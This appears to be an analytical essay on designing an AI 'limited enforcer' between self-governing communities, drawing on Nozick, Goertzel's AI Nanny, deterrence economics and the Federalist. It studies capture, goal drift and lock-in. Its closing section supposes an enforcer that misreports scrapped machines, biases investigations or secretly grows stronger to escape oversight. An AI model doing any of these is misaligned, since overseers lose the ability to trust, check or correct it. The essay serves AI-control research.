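# Limiting the Capability, Resources and Scope of an AI That Enforces Rules Between Communities

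## What a limited enforcer is and why anyone would want one

A limited enforcer is a proposed AI system that upholds a few rules between self-governing communities and that its builders deliberately keep weak enough for people to correct. The proposal starts from a long-run future in which people never agree on one way to live, and sort themselves into many communities with different laws, beliefs and economies. Each community runs its internal affairs as it likes. The only outside rules it has to obey are those between communities, such as a ban on attacking a neighbour. The enforcer detects, prevents or punishes breaches of those rules. Its designers would make it strong enough to deter violations, but would bar it from improving itself, gathering resources or widening its own job.

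Nobody has built a limited enforcer. The idea of the communities comes from political philosophy, and the idea of keeping a powerful AI less capable than it could be comes from writing on AI design.

Suppose two communities of about the same size share a river. Upstream is a strict religious settlement, Downstream is a permissive commercial town, and neither much minds how the other lives. In a dry year, Upstream sends an armed party to seize Downstream's reservoir. If nobody stops it, Downstream has to submit or rearm, and every community that hears the news has a reason to rearm too. Now suppose instead that Upstream leaves Downstream alone but locks its own gates, because too many of its young people keep moving there. The case for letting Upstream be as strict as it likes was that its members chose to live there, which is no longer true once they can't leave. Downstream could march in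 to free them, but that would also mean war. An outside party strong enough to deal with both cases looks better than leaving the two communities to settle them alone.

### Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave this picture its best-known form in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He defended a minimal state, which does little beyond protecting people from force, theft and fraud. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes his argument that such a state would also serve as a framework for a constellation of communities. People would be free to choose between communities but may have little freedom inside the one they choose. A commune may refuse to let members opt out of equal sharing, and a village may restrict which books circulate. Nozick thought a state had no right to impose such rules on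 everyone, but that people could agree to them by contract.

He gave the central authority a short list of jobs. It prevents communities from invading others and seizing their people or assets, adjudicates conflicts that communities cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each individual's right to leave. He knew that these jobs involve hard cases. A person may want to leave just before being punished, or after her community paid for her education on the understanding that she would work there. Children have to learn somehow that other ways of life exist, but their home community may want to keep this from them. He also expected opposition from people he called imperialistic utopians, who would use force to make everyone live by one pattern, and an authority needs real power to hold them back.

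Nozick wrote very little about restraining that power. He asked how people would select the authority and ensure that it did its job and nothing else, but said he had "nothing special to add" to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. He did say that nobody should fix the authority's form permanently, so that later generations could improve it in detail.

According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas objected that the minimal state would spoil the framework it is meant to protect, because a state has "a life, and interests, of its own". He had in mind existing states, which are staffed by people. Part of the appeal of an AI enforcer is that it has no officials with careers to advance. That helps only if the AI has no unwanted aims of its own, which its builders would have to show.

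Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a world similar to Nozick's, but much more vividly. A wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group that wants to found a colony. He then sets up a united government, UniGov, which is an ordinary human institution in the story. Every community contributes to its military, whose only job at first is to crush anyone who invades anyone else. Later UniGov, backed by the same military, also stops communities from harming others through pollution and from pushing media or technology on neighbours who don't want it. It runs embassies where anyone can claim a free ticket out, and if a community uses any coercion to keep a member, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". It also regulates child-rearing, sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities, and charges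 higher taxes to people who receive an expensive schooling in one community and then move somewhere cheaper.

Alexander maintains that UniGov does very little, which is hard to accept after that list. The list got long because each addition addresses a real problem with the version before it. He names no check on UniGov. Early in the essay he observes that a ruler strong enough to end the war of all against all replaces the danger of war with the danger of tyranny, yet he does not return to this when he gives one government the only army and permission to destroy cities. He offers patriotism instead, saying that people love the Archipelago because it lets them stay different. The communities' payments to the military might give them some leverage, though he doesn't present them that way, and a government with an army can usually force communities to pay. The right of exit protects people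 against their own community, but they have nowhere to go to escape UniGov. Alexander treated the Archipelago as a pure case for comparison and did not think it a practical plan.

### Capture, goal drift and lock-in

The missing check becomes more serious if a machine takes UniGov's place, because the machine could in principle be stronger than everyone it polices. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel faced the resulting worries when he proposed, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), a machine guardian that would watch over humanity for up to two centuries. He answered a long list of objections, some more convincingly than others.

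One concern is capture, in which one party gains control of the enforcer and uses it for its own ends. The builders could arrange this by hiding an override in the system. Goertzel replied that developers would have good reason not to, since anyone who suspected them might kidnap and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would make a hidden override less likely. The point about openness is reasonable, but the one about kidnapping looks weak once the system is running, because developers who hold the password could use the enforcer to protect themselves.

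When a faction captures an ordinary police force, other people can disobey it, hide from it or band together against it. None of this would work against an enforcer that can beat all the communities combined, so whoever captures it conquers every community at once. A stronger enforcer also attracts more determined attempts to capture it, because there is more to gain.

Goal drift is a gradual change in what the enforcer pursues, away from what people set it to pursue. Goertzel argued that power corrupts because of human psychology, and that a system built to follow explicit goals has no reason to trade them for selfish ones. His argument addresses selfishness, but drift has other causes. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, brought the proposal to the forum LessWrong, a commenter named jimrandomh pointed out that a system can drift without ever modifying itself, because the world changes and so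 do the definitions through which the system interprets it. For example, a rule against invasion is clear while invasion means soldiers crossing a border. A century later, much of a community's life may run on shared networks, and the enforcer has to decide whether a flood of persuasive messages from a neighboring community counts. Each decision becomes a precedent for the next. No single ruling is outrageous, so there is never an obvious time to object, and if the communities cannot resist the enforcer, their objections don't slow it down anyway.

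Goertzel's remedy was to instruct the machine to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals, though he admitted that it might misread this instruction too. The same commenter under Althaus's post added that an opening for good corrections is also an opening for bad ones. Protection against drift therefore conflicts with protection against capture, because the machine must listen to outsiders if they are to repair a goal that has drifted, but a clever party could then talk it into serving them. This conflict seems hard to resolve purely inside the machine, which is a large part of the argument for an external check, meaning a power outside the enforcer that can detect its misconduct and stop, correct or replace it.

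Lock-in is a state of affairs that people can no longer change, even if almost all of them want to. It can happen without any misconduct, because an enforcer that faithfully carries out its original instructions will lock in whatever mistakes they contain. Goertzel considered what happens if someone spots a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it is too late to undo anything, and his entire answer was "Oops." Another commenter on Althaus's post doubted that a temporary guardian would stay temporary, and gave the example of the British income tax, which Parliament introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and has renewed every year since. Parliament could still let the tax lapse next year, but no vote could end the rule of an enforcer that nobody can overrule.

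Lock-in can also be mistaken for success. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) revisits Nozick's picture for a world with very capable AI and describes two bad outcomes. In one, a single culture absorbs all the others. In the other, every community seals itself so thoroughly that nobody can leave and no idea can get in. Aaron Aggarwal, in a passage of the same essay, argues that defences against the first outcome, such as closed borders and filtered information, tend to produce the second, and that a UniGov-like authority could impose these defences centrally. Alexander's UniGov already blocks unwanted media at the border. A stronger and more zealous version could keep perfect peace among communities that nobody can leave.

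The main reason to want a limited enforcer is that people could still repair the damage if it were captured or drifted. Weak institutions are captured or drift all the time, and people mostly repair the damage. They couldn't do this with an irresistible enforcer, so its capture or drift would be locked in.

### Three limits that come apart

An enforcer can be limited in several ways, which proposals often fail to distinguish. A capability cap restricts how well the enforcer can plan, invent, persuade or fight. A resource cap restricts the computing power, energy, materials, money and weapons it holds. A scope limit lists the only matters on which it may act and the only means it may use. Designers who want the capability cap to last also need a self-improvement cap, which stops the enforcer from raising its own abilities directly or by building successors and helpers.

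The enforcer's strength, meaning its ability to prevail in a conflict, comes mostly from its capability and resources. Scope does not affect strength. A guard who is allowed into only one room, for example, is no weaker for it. A scope limit restricts only what the enforcer is permitted to do, so it holds only while the enforcer respects it or someone else can force it to.

An enforcer can therefore have a narrow remit and overwhelming power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written on the dangers of advanced AI, imagined something similar in *What I Think, If Not Why*. In his picture, a benevolent superintelligence sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background like the laws of nature, and shuts itself down when nobody needs it any more. He offered this as his own guess at a good outcome and said he could not simply program it in. An AI "nightwatchman" permitted only to prevent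 force between groups could also have overwhelming power. In both cases, people would have to rely on the AI to behave well, because they could do nothing if it didn't.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, has a narrow mandate and little power. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an opinion piece that starts from Alexander's Archipelago, credits the agency's successes to its narrow mandate, because governments would stop cooperating if activists used inspections to push other causes. The piece concludes that the more power a central body needs, the fewer tasks it should have. One agency is weak evidence for a general rule, and the piece oversimplifies UniGov by treating the right of exit as its whole mandate. But the example does show that the breadth of a body's mandate is separate from its power, since the piece concedes that powerful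 countries can ignore the agency, and the narrow mandate has not changed that.

The opposite combination is also possible. An AI council could have authority over school lessons, diets and marriage customs in every community, but no means of pressure beyond a written reprimand. It would annoy everyone without being able to deter them from breaking its rules. An invader could ignore it, and so could a village that wanted to keep its own diet.

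An AI can also have great capability and few resources, or the reverse. A brilliant system that controls no machines has to work through people, who can refuse, while a system of modest intelligence with a million armed robots doesn't need their cooperation.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The 2011 proposal is a good test of these distinctions because it seems to be the first detailed design for a guardian with a deliberate limit on its intelligence, though it had forerunners. The subtitle of *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) already mentions an "AI Big Brother" and a "Singularity Steward". The Singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. LessWrong readers also recalled an older "sysop scenario". Goertzel believed that people could not halt dangerous technology and did not yet know how to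 build a safe superintelligence, so he suggested a less intelligent machine to keep conditions stable until they learned how. It was meant to protect humanity from its own inventions rather than keep the peace between communities, but the design problem is nearly the same.

He listed these restraints:

- general intelligence only somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes;
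- a strong built-in resistance to changing the goals its makers gave it;
- the same resistance to any quick change in how intelligent it is;
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
- a mandate to be open-minded about the possibility that it is misinterpreting its goals;
- an obligation to hand the world over to a smarter AI after 200 years at most.

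The same machine would have access to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars, and home and building automation systems. Its tasks would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals.

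So the Nanny has a capability cap, a partial self-improvement cap, almost no resource cap, and a scope that covers most of human life. Even the capability cap is generous, since the gap between people and apes has left the apes with no say in what happens to them. The inhibition on self-improvement covers only rapid change, so the Nanny could still improve a lot over 200 years. On LessWrong, jimrandomh thought a freeze on intelligence was a sensible safeguard during development and testing, but argued that a capped AI with full control of the world keeps most of the dangers of an uncapped one. Another reader of Althaus's post remarked that anyone with all those robots would need only mildly intelligent systems to do a lot of good. Such systems must also be enough to do a lot of harm.

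The inhibition against unpopular actions is the closest thing in the design to democratic control, but it is weaker than it sounds. Whether people object to an action depends heavily on how someone presents it, as jimrandomh noted, and a machine cleverer than its public could split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces. The handover is also a problem, because the successor would itself be a threatening technology, and somebody would have to research and test it under a guardian ordered to suppress such technologies. Carl Shulman, replying in the same thread, supposed that the ban would probably cover only unauthorised work. Even so, control would pass to another machine rather than back to people. Goertzel called the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary, and the later journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), makes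 the deadline optional by allowing for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

People also disagree about whether the caps make the machine any easier to build safely. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny requires solutions to most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, the project of building a superintelligence that reliably shares human values. Goertzel found the stronger claim, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI, wholly implausible, because a Nanny mostly avoids the problem of keeping goals stable through radical self-modification. He has a point about self-modification, but most of the difficulty his critics raised is in stating the goals correctly to begin with, and a cap on intelligence doesn't help much with that. If the critics are right, a cap is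 worth having mainly because it could leave people able to fix a badly stated goal later.

Every restraint on Goertzel's AI Nanny sits inside the machine, and no court, alliance or army in the design could stop it if those restraints failed. This was deliberate, and even Goertzel's reply to the worry about smarter rivals relied on the Nanny being far more capable than everyone it supervised. A limited enforcer would have to do its job without that kind of superiority. It must be strong enough to make seizing a reservoir or locking the gates a losing move, even for the strongest community in the world, but weak enough that the communities together can overrule it. There may be no level of strength that meets both requirements.

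## How much strength deterrence requires

The lower limit on an enforcer's strength depends on what a community stands to gain by breaking a rule. The economist Gary Becker worked out the standard version of this calculation for ordinary crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when they expect more from the offence than from spending their time and resources some other way. An offender gets Y from the offence and pays a penalty f with probability p, so the expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this comes to Y − pf. If g is what a violation is worth over and above complying, and s is the cost of the sanction to the violator, punishment deters the violation when

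p × s > g

Schaub (2009) similarly describes the deterrence of military adversaries as a comparison between the expected value of complying and that of defying, so the condition also applies to communities. Suppose Downstream's reservoir is worth 10 to Upstream, and Upstream would lose 20 from the enforcer's sanction. Upstream is deterred as long as it thinks the chance of punishment is above one half.

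In theory, this allows a very small enforcer, because severity can make up for a low probability of punishment. An enforcer that punishes only one violation in a hundred would need a sanction that imposes a loss of more than 1,000. But a community may not have 1,000 to lose, and much of the loss would fall on residents who had no say in the raid. Governments face similar limits. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020) points out that the US Constitution restricts how harshly the state may punish, and that the American penalty for negligently underreporting income is 20 percent of the unpaid tax. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment affects offending more than its severity does, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why.

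Game theorists object to relying on severity for a different reason. If harsher penalties frighten offenders, inspectors can inspect less, and crime returns to its earlier level. Rauhut and Junker (2009) argue in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* that punishment works on people because they don't reason that far ahead. An AI enforcer might well reason that far ahead, which is a reason to fix its inspection rate by rule instead of leaving it to the AI's judgment.

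### Deterring a hundred communities with five sanctions

An offender's chance of punishment also depends on how many others are breaking the rules at the same time. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) compares offenders to prey animals, which are safer in a herd. When offences are common, each one carries little risk, which keeps them common, but the same police force can keep rare offences rare by giving each offender its full attention. One place can therefore settle into either a high or a low rate of violation with the same laws, people and police.

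In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman explains the idea with a two-person game. Al and Bob each have to obey a rule that costs $10 to follow. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authority can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a half chance of paying the penalty, for an expected cost of $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying. Al moves first and can predict that Bob will break the rule if Al does. So both break it, and the authority punishes one of them. If the authority could punish two people per round, both would comply and it would punish nobody.

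The enforcer can get the same result without extra capacity by announcing that it will punish Al if both break the rule. Al then complies, which leaves Bob as the only possible target, so Bob complies too.

In *The dynamics of deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) extended this to larger groups with game theory and computer simulations. They found that if potential offenders are deterrable enough, a higher chance of punishment can reduce the amount of punishment actually inflicted, because it tips the group from the high-violation state into the low one. Tipping the group takes less punishment when sanctions are concentrated on a few offenders at a time than when they are spread at random, especially if warnings come first. Kleiman adds in his blog post that a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect if it tips the group. This is attractive for a limited enforcer because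 the communities could lend it extra strength during a crisis and take it back afterwards, provided they are still able to.

The same approach works on offenders who don't calculate. Kleiman's book has a simulation in which a probation officer can punish at most eight violators a week. According to the description quoted in samil's *Crime*, a program for rerunning the simulation, each probationer starts with a random tendency to break the rule. That tendency rises every time he gets away with a violation and falls every time the officer punishes him. The officer concentrates on a small group until its members behave, then adds more people to the group.

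This example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Each of 100 communities would gain 10 by violating a rule, a sanctioned community loses 20, and the enforcer can carry out five sanctions at a time. Suppose first that it picks its targets at random from the violators. If there are k violators, and k is at least five, each has a 5/k chance of being punished and an expected loss of 100/k.

| Communities violating | Chance of punishment | Expected sanction | Net gain from violating |
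|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 20 | −10 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 5% | 1 | 9 |

Deterrence fails once the number of violating communities, k, reaches 10. Violators lose on average and have reason to stop while k is below 10, but once it is higher, every community that still complies has a reason to join them. If the enforcer kept choosing which violators to sanction at random, it would need to be able to impose more than 50 sanctions at once to make violation unprofitable even when every community violates.

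Now suppose the enforcer publishes a list of all 100 communities and commits itself to punishing violators in that order. Any of the first five that violated would certainly face a penalty of 20 for a gain of 10, whatever anyone else did, so they comply. The next five can work out that nobody above them will use up the sanctions. They would certainly be punished too, so they comply. The same reasoning continues down the list to the hundredth community, so the enforcer punishes nobody. Chassang and colleagues prove more generally, for taxpayers facing audits, that the capacity for one audit is enough to make any number of people comply, if everyone is able to comply and follows the reasoning.

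A fixed list treats communities unequally, which some of them will resent. Chassang and colleagues reply that the inequality affects only those who refuse to comply, since everyone who complies gets the same treatment. The enforcer could also rank violations by when they happen. Operation Ceasefire, a programme that began in Boston in the 1990s, did this with gang killings. The police told the gangs together that dedicated officers would go after whoever committed the next few murders, so no gang wanted to go first. Ranking by seriousness works less well. According to the law review article *Strategic Enforcement*, violators respond to a policy of punishing the worst first by scaling down until they are all violating at the same modest level, where nobody stands out and nobody gets punished. Communities under such a policy might give up invasions but keep carrying out small raids indefinitely.

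### How well priority works in practice

Chassang and colleagues tested the idea on paid online participants in groups of ten. Each owed 100 points and could settle for an amount that rose from 80 to 92 over 30 seconds. The experimenters then audited two people in each group who had not settled and took the full 100 from them. Two people in each group were unable to settle but could still be audited. Of those who could settle, 47.7 percent did so under random audits and 54.4 percent when they knew their place in line for an audit. The share rose to 66.6 percent when the screen also updated each player's place as others settled.

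In theory it should have been close to 100 percent. It probably fell short because each person has to trust the reasoning of everyone further up the line. Chassang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which most people manage fewer than two rounds of such reasoning, and the worked example takes twenty. Communities with good advisers would probably do better than people playing for a few dollars, but an enforcer would be unwise to depend on that. The enforcer could instead publish each community's current place in line, or work in stages as the probation officer does.

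*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports a trial of staged enforcement with 13,432 property owners who were behind on their taxes in a district of Lima, Peru. The city could order banks to seize money from only about 400 people a month. For half a year, it handled a control group in its usual way, warning most people and then pursuing some of them. In the treatment group, it gave the 400 or so people at the top of the list a firm deadline, usually about six weeks away, and as they paid, others took their places. The city seized money about equally often in both groups, 533 times in the treatment group and 531 in the control group, but collected 9.2 percent more from the treatment group, or 7.5 percent more after correcting for a few large payments.

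That improvement is useful but modest. The district was relatively affluent and usually collected most of its taxes in the end, so the trial offers little evidence about how to restore compliance where nearly everyone is breaking the rules. It is more worrying for an enforcer that people at the bottom of the list, who got no deadline, became slightly less likely to pay. Taxpayers at the bottom can infer that nothing will happen to them for a while. The city can still collect their debts the next year, but a community at the bottom of an enforcer's list might use the delay to take a neighbour's land.

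### What the example assumes

The example works only if the enforcer reliably detects violations. Even the community at the top of the list will violate if it thinks the chance of being caught is below one half, because the expected penalty, 20 times that chance, is then less than the gain of 10. The enforcer can relax this requirement by making violators give back what they took. A community that loses the 10 and a further 20 when caught will not violate if the chance of detection is above one third.

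The enforcer also has to know what communities stand to gain. Even a certain sanction of 20 does not deter a community that secretly values the reservoir at 25, or one that cannot comply, for example because its government has lost control of its own militia. Chassang and colleagues show that if a share q of a large population cannot comply and the authority can punish a share α, the threat works only for the top fraction α/q of the list. If there are 100 communities and the enforcer can sanction five, ten holdouts would limit compliance to about the top 50. To deter the rest, the enforcer therefore needs capacity for at least one more sanction than there are holdouts.

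The enforcer also needs some margin. If each community independently has a 4 percent chance of being a holdout, the average number of holdouts is a manageable four, but there will be five or more about 37 percent of the time. Publishing everyone's current place, which helped in the experiment, would then do harm, because communities further down could see that the enforcer had no sanctions left for them. Holdouts can also appear by accident. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) shows that when regulators have small budgets, honest mistakes by a few firms can tip an industry from high to low compliance. A warning that lets a firm correct itself before prosecution makes this much less likely. An enforcer should likewise give a community whose patrol has strayed over a border a chance to withdraw before using up a sanction on it.

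Unlike taxpayers, communities can fight back, so the enforcer must be able to defeat each one it punishes. Some sanctions need no fighting, such as freezing accounts or cutting a community off from a shared network, but a self-sufficient community could ignore them. For sanctions that do require force, the strength the enforcer needs depends on how many it must impose at once. Suppose there are 100 communities, each with a strength of 1, and overcoming one takes 1.5 times its strength. Punishing five at once then takes a strength of 7.5, compared with the communities' combined 100. That is far below any ceiling on the enforcer's strength that would let the communities overrule it.

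The enforcer needs more strength if one community is much stronger than the others. Suppose one has a strength of 40 and the other 99 have a combined strength of 60. The enforcer then needs a strength of 60 to defeat that one community, as much as all the others have together. Choosing the order of punishment carefully doesn't lower this requirement, because the strongest community has to believe that it would lose even if the enforcer had nobody else to deal with. The minimum therefore depends much more on the strength of the strongest community than on the number of communities, and it rises whenever that community grows stronger.

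Finally, the example assumes that violators do not pay one another. Suppose all 100 communities agree to violate together. The five at the top of the list each gain 10 and lose 20, so they need 10 apiece in compensation, or 50 in total. The other 95 can cover this by paying about 0.53 each out of their gains of 10. A group that shares its gains and losses profits whenever its total gain exceeds the total sanction, regardless of the order of the list. With five sanctions of 20, any group of more than ten communities profits. To make a pact of all 100 unprofitable, the enforcer would again need capacity for more than 50 sanctions.

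Such pacts are hard to keep, because a community that has collected its share of the loot can refuse to pay those that took the punishment, and no court will make it pay. The enforcer could also pardon the first member to report a pact. Still, a few neighbours that trust one another could keep such a pact, and allies that share the costs of punishment might also fight the enforcer together.

### Acts that call for denial

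Everything so far concerns deterrence by punishment, which leaves a community able to break a rule but makes it regret doing so. The alternative is deterrence by denial, which makes the violation impossible or bound to fail. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction during the Cold War, contrasting the threat to bomb an invader's cities with an army that could stop the invasion.

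Punishment can be enough when an occasional failure is tolerable. Suppose the threat of punishment gives each community a 99.9 percent chance of not committing a given violation in any year. Across 100 communities and 100 years, there would be about ten violations. If the violation is seizing a reservoir, the enforcer can return the reservoir and compensate its owners. If the violation is releasing an engineered plague that could kill everyone, the chance of getting through the century without a release is about 1 in 22,000. After a release, there might be nobody left to punish or to carry out the punishment. On a smaller scale, punishment also fails to deter attacks that would disable the enforcer, because an attacker who expects to succeed has no reason to fear being punished later.

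Some violators do not fear the loss either. In Becker's formula, the threat works through the difference between U(Y) and U(Y − f), which may be zero for people who welcome martyrdom or expect the world to end next year. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States government similarly doubted that traditional deterrence would work against terrorists who seek death and have no state to protect. A community is usually easier to deter than a lone fanatic, since it has land, children and a future to lose. But a small sect could found a community, and under the framework's rules nobody could stop it just for having strange beliefs.

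Denial needs far more surveillance than punishment does. An enforcer that relies on punishment can watch the borders and wait for an army to cross one. To prevent a plague made in a laboratory, it has to find the laboratory beforehand, inside a community that was promised control of its own affairs. Many of the tools used to make a plague are also used to make vaccines, so the enforcer also has to judge what people intend. Every community would have to accept inspections because of what a few might do.

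An enforcer that must intercept attacks also needs more strength, because a priority list no longer lets it cover many communities with a few sanctions. Five sanctions can deter 100 communities because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so the same sanction can immediately be used to threaten the next community. But the resources used to intercept one attack can't be used elsewhere until the interception is over. If twenty communities attack at once, the enforcer must be able to stop all twenty, and announcing that it will stop five of them in a certain order doesn't protect the victims of the other fifteen.

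Denial does not require an enforcer that watches everything. Some dangerous projects depend on a scarce material or machine, and controlling its supply is much easier than searching every building. Communities can also provide part of the denial themselves, with walls, secure networks and stocks of vaccine, without making the enforcer any stronger. A sensible design would use punishment for the many violations that people can put right and reserve denial for a short list of catastrophes. That short list would probably still account for most of the surveillance and a large part of the strength the enforcer needs, so adding one more item could require much more of both.

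### Hobbes, Hamilton and the Articles of Confederation

Political writers have long warned against governments that are too weak. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes listed the diseases that destroy states and put "want of absolute power" first. He argued that some rulers, to win a crown, accept less power than peace and defence require. When such a ruler later has to take back the missing power, this looks unjust, and people rebel. Hobbes blamed William the Conqueror's oath to respect the liberty of the Church for Thomas Becket's defiance of Henry II a century later. He traced the barons' revolt against King John to the concessions William Rufus made to win their support for his claim to the throne. In both cases, he noted, the rebels had foreign help.

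Hobbes also rejected putting a check on the ruler. He argued that whoever can judge and punish the sovereign is the real sovereign, and then somebody must be able to punish that one, and so on without end. He admitted that people might imagine many bad consequences of unlimited power, but thought the war of all against all was worse.

Alexander Hamilton made a more practical case, using the government his readers lived under as his example. The Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, joined thirteen American states under a Congress that could not levy taxes. Congress asked each state for a set sum, called a requisition, but could not force the states to pay. It asked for $8 million for 1782 and had received only about $1.5 million by the end of 1783. According to the legal scholar Calvin Johnson in *Righteous Anger at the Wicked States* (2005), the requisition of 1786 called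 for $3.8 million and brought in $663. That winter, when armed farmers were closing the courts in Massachusetts, Congress could not pay for troops, and merchants helped to finance the militia that suppressed the uprising.

In *Federalist* 15 (1787), Hamilton explained that a law without a penalty is only advice. Non-payment spread because states that had paid saw others that had not, and asked why they should carry more than their share. Violations also spread in Kleiman's model, but for a different reason: each one leaves the punisher with less capacity to deal with the rest. Congress had no punishments to begin with. Hamilton thought the basic mistake was to make laws for states instead of individuals. A court can punish a person, but coercing a whole state takes an army, so every breach becomes a war. In the next essay he added that delinquent states would band together for defence, and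 that a large one could usually win over some of its neighbours.

In *Federalist* 23, Alexander Hamilton concluded that the power to provide for the common defence should have no limits, because nobody can foresee the dangers a nation will face or the means it will need to meet them.

The failure of the requisitions is strong evidence against an enforcer with no sanctions, but much weaker evidence about one of a carefully chosen size. In the worked example, Congress would have had a capacity of zero, so no order of priority could have helped it. Congress also needed a steady flow of money from every state, whereas an enforcer between communities mostly needs them not to attack each other or lock people in. Congress did rather better at the job that most resembled an enforcer's. In 1782 a court set up under the Articles awarded the Wyoming Valley to Pennsylvania, and Connecticut, which had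 also claimed it, accepted the ruling. Settlers in the valley went on fighting, but the two states did not go to war.

Hamilton's point about coercing whole states is harder to dismiss, because a limited enforcer is meant to police communities and not their members. If Upstream's leaders send a raiding party, punishing Upstream could mean fighting a war against everyone who lives there. Arresting the leaders would take much less strength and might be fairer, but the enforcer would have to act inside communities that had been promised self-government.

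The argument of *Federalist* 23 applies to any fixed limit on the enforcer's size, because a size that is right today may be too small for a danger nobody has foreseen. Hamilton, however, was thinking partly of foreign empires whose strength Americans could neither limit nor inspect. If every community belongs to the framework, the enforcer knows all its possible opponents and can measure the strength of most of them, though secret weapons and rapid growth would still make its estimates unreliable. Granting broad power was also safer in Hamilton's case because elected officials would hold it, whereas an AI enforcer is not elected.

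In chapter 17 of Leviathan, Hobbes wrote that the number of people needed for safety depends on the enemy. A group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not so obvious that he is tempted to attack. This is close to the standard a limited enforcer has to meet, and it does not require absolute power.

His warning about rulers who accept too little power still applies if the designers set the enforcer's strength too low. A community might then start a war that the enforcer cannot stop. The enforcer could save the victims by seizing more weapons than its limits allow, but the other communities would have no safe way to tell whether it was rescuing a neighbour or taking over, and they would have good reason to fight it in either case.

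## How weak the enforcer must stay for others to check it

The enforcer must stay weak enough for the communities to overrule it. Hobbes's objection that every check needs a further check is less troubling here because the communities hold the power to overrule jointly, and none of them can use it alone.

For such a check to work, people outside the enforcer have to notice that it is misbehaving. Enough of them then have to agree that it is, act together to stop it, and succeed.

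### Madison's army and militia

James Madison quantified this problem as early as 1788, in *Federalist* 46. Critics of the proposed US Constitution feared that the new federal government would raise an army and crush the states. Madison thought this absurd but worked through the scenario. By the best estimate he knew, no country could keep more than one person in a hundred in a standing army, or one in twenty-five of those able to bear arms, which meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers for the United States. He argued that they would face a militia of nearly half a million men, defending their own liberties under officers chosen from among themselves.

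The states' militia would outnumber the army by about 17 to 1, so it wouldn't have to be complete or especially good. If beating an opponent takes 1.5 times its strength, as in the earlier example, the states would need the equivalent of 45,000 regular soldiers. Half a million militiamen would be enough if each were worth 9 percent of a regular, or 18 percent if half of them stayed at home.

Madison thought organisation mattered at least as much as guns. He thought the peoples of Europe might overthrow their rulers with weapons alone, but was sure they would if they also had local governments to "collect the national will, and direct the national force". He also counted on people noticing a dangerous army, because it could become a threat only if the states watched it grow for years and kept supplying it. Elsewhere in *Federalist* 46 he recalled that even during the struggle for independence,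 once the first enthusiasm for Congress had passed, people's loyalty returned to their own state governments.

Madison closed by arguing that either the federal government depends on the people, which restrains it, or it doesn't, in which case it lacks their confidence and the states will easily defeat it. He overlooked that a government can keep the confidence of most people while it mistreats a few, and that the states may take different sides. He had imagined a federal army fighting all the states, but when eleven states broke away in 1860 and 1861, most of the others supplied the soldiers who defeated them. Few people now regret that result, because the war ended slavery.

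Madison's numbers are also less reassuring when the enforcer is an AI. His limit on the size of an army came from how many people a population can spare from other work. Robots aren't drawn from the population, so an AI enforcer has no such limit, and its designers would have to impose one.

Madison's army was easy to check partly because it was too small to do the enforcing Hamilton wanted from it. A state that supplied a tenth of the militia could field 50,000 men, more than the whole federal army. The army could be sure of defeating that state only if each regular were as effective as two and a half militiamen.

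### Noticing in time

An AI enforcer's misconduct could be much less visible than an eighteenth-century army. The enforcer might investigate complaints against one community more thoroughly than complaints against another, with a defensible reason in each case. It might also keep machines in reserve while reporting them as scrapped.

Catching misconduct by the enforcer depends more on how clever it is than on how well it fights. Oversight fails more often as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates that chains of AI overseers succeed between 9 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the task, against a system with a 400-point lead on a chess-style rating scale, and less often against stronger systems. An enforcer could therefore be weak enough for the communities to defeat but too clever for them to catch. Capping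 its weapons would not prevent this, which is a separate reason to cap its capability.

A lower starting strength does give the communities more time to respond, though. Suppose they could overrule an enforcer with a strength of up to 6, and it secretly begins to double its strength every year. They would have about three months to find out and act if it started at 5, and about nineteen months if it started at 2.

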